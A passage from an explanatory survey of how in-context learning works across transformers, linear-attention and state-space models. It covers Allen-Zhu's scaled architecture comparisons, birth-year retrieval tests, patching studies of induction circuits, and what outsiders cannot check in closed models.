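- GLA5, a version of gated linear attention, lets the old memory fade a little at each token and adds the new key-value pair.
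- GDN2, a version of Gated DeltaNet, first looks up what the memory returns for the new key and then writes only the correction.
- Mamba2 is a state-space model, a recurrent network whose memory fades at a rate that depends on the current token.

Half of the models also have Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours:

h'_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3},

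where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and the weights w are learned. On A B C A, a Canon layer can copy A into the vector at B, which is the job of the previous-token head in an induction circuit. Canon layers thus resemble the smeared keys that let one-layer models form induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' experiment. Allen-Zhu offers this only as an illustration, because Canon layers in the first block alone gave a small fraction of the gain on multi-step tasks in the small models.

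The comparisons are unusually careful. Each model was trained at its two or three best learning rates, and the linear models had the same number of parameters and the same amount of memory. A single run at the largest size cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds.

| Prediction from small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
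|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Confirmed in all eight matched pairs |
| Among linear models, they help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Confirmed at every size |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Confirmed at every size |
| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible but less convincing | Confirmed |
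| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models fail at two steps | Untestable, as nearly all models still fail |

At 8 billion parameters, transformers with Canon layers averaged 67.7 on 13 standard benchmarks, only slightly higher than the 66.9 for transformers without them. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model with Canon layers matched the other model's final score with about 30% fewer training tokens. The transformers with Canon layers also used rotary position encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the comparison tests both changes together.

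The middle column shows that a correct prediction can look false when an experiment is too small to detect the effect. The larger runs also used better data, and Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the data or the number of tokens made the difference. The results support using small models to rank architectures. They are weaker evidence about circuits because they measure only losses and test scores, and two large models can rank as predicted without computing their answers the way the small ones did.

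### Retrieving a birth year from 500 tokens

Benchmark averages made the linear models look at least as good as transformers. With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 scored slightly higher than the best transformer at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five sentences such as "[Name] was born in the year of 1987", interleaved with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one person's year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy depended on the amount of background text as follows:

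| Background tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

With 500 background tokens, the accuracy of the smallest linear models fell as low as 72.5%. A prompt with 4,000 background tokens can slightly exceed the training length of the 8-billion-parameter models, but a prompt with 2,000 is well within it.

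A common retrieval test does not detect this weakness. It hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in other text, and all the one-trillion-token models scored at least 99.4% on it with 500 tokens. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the sentence standing out, which gives the model a signal to keep it, while a birth year blends in with the text around it.

This points to a basic difference in when selection happens. A softmax head keeps the keys of all earlier tokens and selects among them once it has the query. A linear layer has to select what to write and what to let fade before the query arrives. Allen-Zhu argues that capacity is not the problem, since each layer's memory holds about a million numbers at the largest size. Five birth years would fit, but the memory also takes in the background text before the query indicates which facts are needed.

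Every question was about the first of the five people, whose sentence is the oldest. That is probably the hardest case for a memory that fades, so asking about the others too would show how much fading contributes. Allen-Zhu also leaves open whether far longer training or better data would close the gap.

### A question that takes two lookups

In a second task, three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people. If Ben was born in 1962 and Dora was born in the same year as Ben, one head can retrieve "Ben" for Dora, and a later head then needs "Ben" in its query to find 1962. These heads compose through queries, whereas those in the simplest induction circuit compose through keys.

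Guessing gives 33.3%. Even with no background text, every model stayed within five percentage points of that, except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Allen-Zhu also tried hybrids of attention and linear layers and reports that none became reliable, but gives no figures.

In the small-scale experiments, which included multi-step retrieval in training, a transformer with Canon layers quickly reached near-perfect accuracy, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the failure. Models seem to barely learn the skill from a trillion tokens of ordinary text, so Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of multi-step retrieval early in pretraining.

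The result applies to base models that had at most ten tokens for their answer and saw no worked examples. A production model that reasons in writing could first note that Dora's year is the same as Ben's and then look up Ben's year, which turns the problem into two single lookups. The failure therefore concerns what these networks compute without writing down an intermediate step.

### Components that small models leave out

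This study used transformers with MLP blocks, many heads and rotary positions, and trained them on natural text with AdamW. It kept nearly all of these choices fixed, so it can't show the effect of each one. Other work has tested several of them separately, mostly in small networks.

| Often left out | Has a study tested its effect? | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Yes, in small models | Muşat and colleagues: with three layers, the induction circuit can form in any of three pairs of layers. Raj and Reddy: depth helps when an early result changes what is worth measuring next. |
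| MLP blocks | Yes, in small models | Gibson and colleagues: MLP blocks can encode and decode an average of the whole sequence, with no matching head. |
| Rotary positions | Partly | Gibson and colleagues: the law for when induction heads form failed with rotary positions and AdamW together. Allen-Zhu: in small models with Canon layers, rotating a quarter of the dimensions worked better than rotating all or none. |
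| Many heads | Yes, in small models | Singh and colleagues: several heads learn the same job. Minegishi and colleagues: accuracy can rise smoothly while individual heads change abruptly. |
| Natural text | Yes for circuits and designs, no for most timing laws | Olsson and colleagues: induction heads form in language models. Allen-Zhu: rankings of designs carry over. |
| Adaptive optimisers | Yes, in small models | Gibson and colleagues: with AdamW, the time to form an induction head hardly depended on sequence length in one setting. |
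| Post-training | Not directly in any of these studies | Allen-Zhu tested base models only. Kamath and colleagues studied a post-trained model without comparing it with its base version. |

Post-training is the largest gap between small models and production systems. It could leave an induction head's weights almost unchanged and still alter the features the head receives from earlier layers, or how later layers use its output. Comparing the same heads before and after post-training would test this directly, but requires both versions of a model.

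Testing components one at a time also doesn't show how they interact. Large models differ from small ones in optimiser, position scheme and training data all at once.

### How recent open-weight models change attention

Recent models also depart from the standard attention head. Allen-Zhu gives examples of several changes, and each affects an assumption behind the mechanistic accounts.

| Change | Example | Assumption it breaks |
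|---|---|---|
| Shared keys and values | Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but 8 sets of keys and values | Each head has its own separate query-key product |
| Normalised queries and keys | Allen-Zhu's 1.3- and 3-billion-parameter transformers | The score is bilinear, and larger weights make it sharper |
| Short convolutions on keys | Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion) | A head needs an earlier layer to learn what preceded a token |
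| Windowed attention | A 4-billion-parameter model for speed tests, where three in four attention layers read only 2,048 tokens | A head can read any earlier token |
| Linear layers alongside attention | Jamba, Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1 | Every layer selects with softmax |

In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key map. Their query-key products can weight the same key features differently, but no head can respond to a feature that the shared map discards. During training, the map's gradient sums contributions from all four heads, so a theory that follows each head separately no longer describes how the map is learned.

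Normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard size before the dot product. Doubling the query matrix then leaves the score unchanged, and only a separate learned scale can sharpen attention. This affects results such as Gonon and colleagues' theorem, in which softmax sharpens because the query-key product keeps growing.

A convolution on the keys works like the smeared keys, so a single layer can do an induction head's matching. Finding no previous-token head in Inkling or Marin would therefore not show that the model lacks induction.

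In a layer with windowed attention, an induction head can't find a match outside the window unless earlier layers have moved the information into the window. Sparse attention lets a head read only a chosen subset of earlier tokens. If a separate component chooses the subset, explaining the selection means explaining that component as well as the query-key product.

Linear layers require the largest change to the theory. Jamba and Qwen3-Next alternate them with attention layers, and Falcon-H1 runs the two side by side. In gated linear attention, the output at position i is a sum of earlier values v_j with weights

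k_j^T D_{j+1} D_{j+2} … D_i q_i,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that sets how much of the memory survives one token. The weight on token j therefore depends on every token between j and i. Listing the feature pairs in W explains only part of it, because a token in between can erase the information whatever the features at the two ends.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

A model's circuit can't be inferred from its accuracy. Arora, Rathi and colleagues showed this in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), using lists such as A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, where the answer is 3, the label paired with C. They trained small models of several architectures on lists of 32 pairs and used patching to find where each model connects an item with its label.

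They first replaced the relevant item, here the earlier C, with another token, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring it at the label 3 recovers the answer, the first layer has stored C there, as in an induction circuit. If only restoring it at the final C works, the first layer has retrieved the answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for models with 256 dimensions. Based is an architecture that combines short convolutions with linear attention.

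| Architecture | Intact | Item replaced | Restored at label | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

Softmax attention and Based use two layers in the same way, except that Based replaces the previous-token head with a short convolution. Mamba completes the retrieval in its first layer, but still depends on a convolution to bring neighbouring tokens together. Accuracy collapsed when the researchers removed this convolution or shortened it to a single token. Arora and colleagues regard this as a form of induction inside one layer, but only one of their trained Mamba models stored the item at its label.

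The circuit also depends on the task and on which components the model has. In a harder version of the task, grammatical rules generate the text, and an item and its label need not be adjacent. Without its convolution, Mamba learned this version by forming a two-layer induction circuit like the one in attention models. So even a correct account of one architecture may not hold after a small change to its design.

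*Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) also proves that a trained one-layer Mamba approximates a form of gradient descent that updates after each example. The bound on Mamba's loss is comparable to that for transformers. The result of these updates generally depends on the order of the examples, unlike the result of a single step on all of them at once. Reordering the prompt could therefore distinguish a model that uses one method from a model that uses the other, even if they have the same average loss.

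### Heads that compensate for one another

Ablation can hide a mechanism when several heads have the same effect. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the correct answer by 3 relative to its only rival, and nothing else favours either answer. With both heads, the correct answer has a probability of 99.8%. Removing either one lowers this to 95.3%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Adding up the drops from removing each head alone would suggest that the two contribute about 9 percentage points together, when the real figure is about 50.

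Neither head changes its behaviour in this example. In other cases, ablating one head may change the output of a later one. For instance, the later head may write more when the earlier head has not already supplied the answer. The measured drop then includes the effect of this change, so it can be much smaller than the removed head's normal contribution.

The redundant induction heads in Singh and colleagues' network are an example of the first problem. Kamath and colleagues suspect the second problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where later heads seem to compensate for interventions on earlier ones.

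Researchers can reduce the problem by removing groups of heads, testing whether a group works without the others, and comparing results when the other heads' attention is free to change and when it is held fixed. The last comparison separates a head's usual contribution from the model's ability to compensate for its removal. These tests do not guarantee that the chosen group is complete. Production models have many more heads, so no one can test every possible group.

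### In-context learning without attention

If so many circuits can produce in-context learning, it may depend less on attention than on the training objective. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that it follows from minimising next-token loss on any architecture. The total loss is a sum over positions, and the lowest possible loss at each position is the uncertainty about the next token given all the earlier ones. If the statistics of the text don't depend on position, this uncertainty can't increase as the context grows, so a model that reaches the minimum must predict at least as well late in the prompt as early on.

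For example, suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time. Before the first toss, the best prediction is 50% heads, with an expected loss of 0.69 nats. After one head, the 90% coin is nine times as likely as the other, and the best prediction is 82% heads. The expected loss falls to 0.47, and it approaches 0.33 as further tosses show which coin is in use. A network that ignored the earlier tosses would have a higher training loss, whatever its architecture.

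With many coins whose biases are evenly spread, the excess loss after ℓ tosses is about 1/(2ℓ) nats, so doubling the context halves it. Riechers and colleagues confirmed this in transformers. They also showed that performance on one coin depends on which others were in the training data. If a model is trained on several coins, its predictions get slightly worse during the first few tosses of a fair coin, because any early run is evidence for a biased one.

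They then compared a transformer with a GRU, a recurrent network without attention, on texts that each follow "Mr." with the same name throughout, either "Dursley" or "Wonka". Both networks reached nearly the same loss at every position, and both improved suddenly during training. A GRU can't form an induction head, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't by itself show that one has formed. This weakens the argument from timing that Olsson and colleagues made for large models, although they had also looked for the heads directly.

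Even simulated chemical reactions can do a simple form of in-context learning. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) trained networks of reactions to report which example in the prompt resembles the query. The reaction rates depend on the whole prompt, and the final concentrations of the substances give the answer. The trained networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on kinds of input absent from training.

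The network learns combinations of all the inputs that are large when a particular example matches the query, rather than comparing the query with each example separately. With two substances and no bias terms, the answer depends only on the sign of one such combination. Reversing the signs of all the inputs therefore reverses the answer, even though the same example still matches, and so accuracy stays near 50%. A third substance gives the network enough freedom to handle both the original and the reversed inputs.

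### Attention and the choice of algorithm

Riechers and colleagues' argument about falling loss is convincing for text like the training data. But it assumes the network gets close to the minimum loss, and it doesn't show which architectures can do so with a given size and amount of data. Their GRU only had to store which of two names had appeared. When Allen-Zhu's models had to retain several ordinary facts over hundreds of tokens, the linear models did worse than transformers trained on the same text.

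Attention can reuse one learned comparison for every pair of tokens, while the chemical network needs separate weights for each example in every reaction, so its number of examples is fixed in advance. If the network has as many substances as examples, 100 examples with eight numbers each require about 8 million weights. A query-key product for eight-dimensional vectors has 64 entries and applies to prompts of any length, though a working transformer also needs other weights.

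Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, make this kind of comparison precise. In their version of linear regression, a label may depend on an input from much earlier in the prompt. They add up each model's excess error over the whole sequence, instead of measuring it only at the end. Which architecture does better depends on the part of the task:

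- To find an earlier input by its content, a state-space model with sigmoid gates needs exponentially more width than softmax attention for the same rate of error.
- To find one at a known distance, attention needs more memory, because a state-space model can use a short convolution.
- To combine evidence over time, a one-layer state-space model has a lower total error than one layer of linear attention. The first gives recent examples more weight, which helps when few have arrived, while the second weights all examples in its window about equally.

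These results show what suitable weights can do, but they don't show that training finds such weights. Experiments with Llama-type transformers and Mamba-2 were consistent with these results.

The two views are therefore compatible. Next-token training rewards any network for using its context, and the architecture makes some ways of doing so much easier than others. The choice of algorithm may matter most on prompts unlike the training data, where two algorithms that gave the same answers in training can give different ones. Riechers and colleagues leave that case open.

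### What outsiders cannot check in closed models

Each kind of evidence about in-context learning requires a different kind of access.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model improve with context? | Its answers, and preferably its token probabilities |
| Which positions does a head read, and does the answer depend on it? | Internal vectors, and the ability to change them |
| Which feature pairs does the query-key product favour? | The weights |
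| When did a circuit form? | Snapshots from training |
| Is the task in the prompt new to the model? | The training data |

For a closed model, outsiders usually have only the first. They may not know whether the model's heads share keys or whether some layers are linear, so they can't tell which theory to apply. Anthropic's researchers could examine feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had its weights, but outside groups can't repeat those interventions or look for cases that the published examples miss.

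Allen-Zhu released the 16 transformers but not the 48 linear models, so finding out why the linear models lose a birth year requires retraining them. The published accuracies don't show whether the models failed to store the year or failed to read it back. Even when weights are released, they often come without the training data or snapshots from training, which rules out most tests of how the models' circuits formed.

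Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They list the transfer of methods beyond transformers as an open problem. The gap is wider for outsiders, who can give a closed model the birth-year questions but can't tell from a correct answer whether a softmax head found the year, a recurrent memory kept it, or hidden written reasoning copied it out first.
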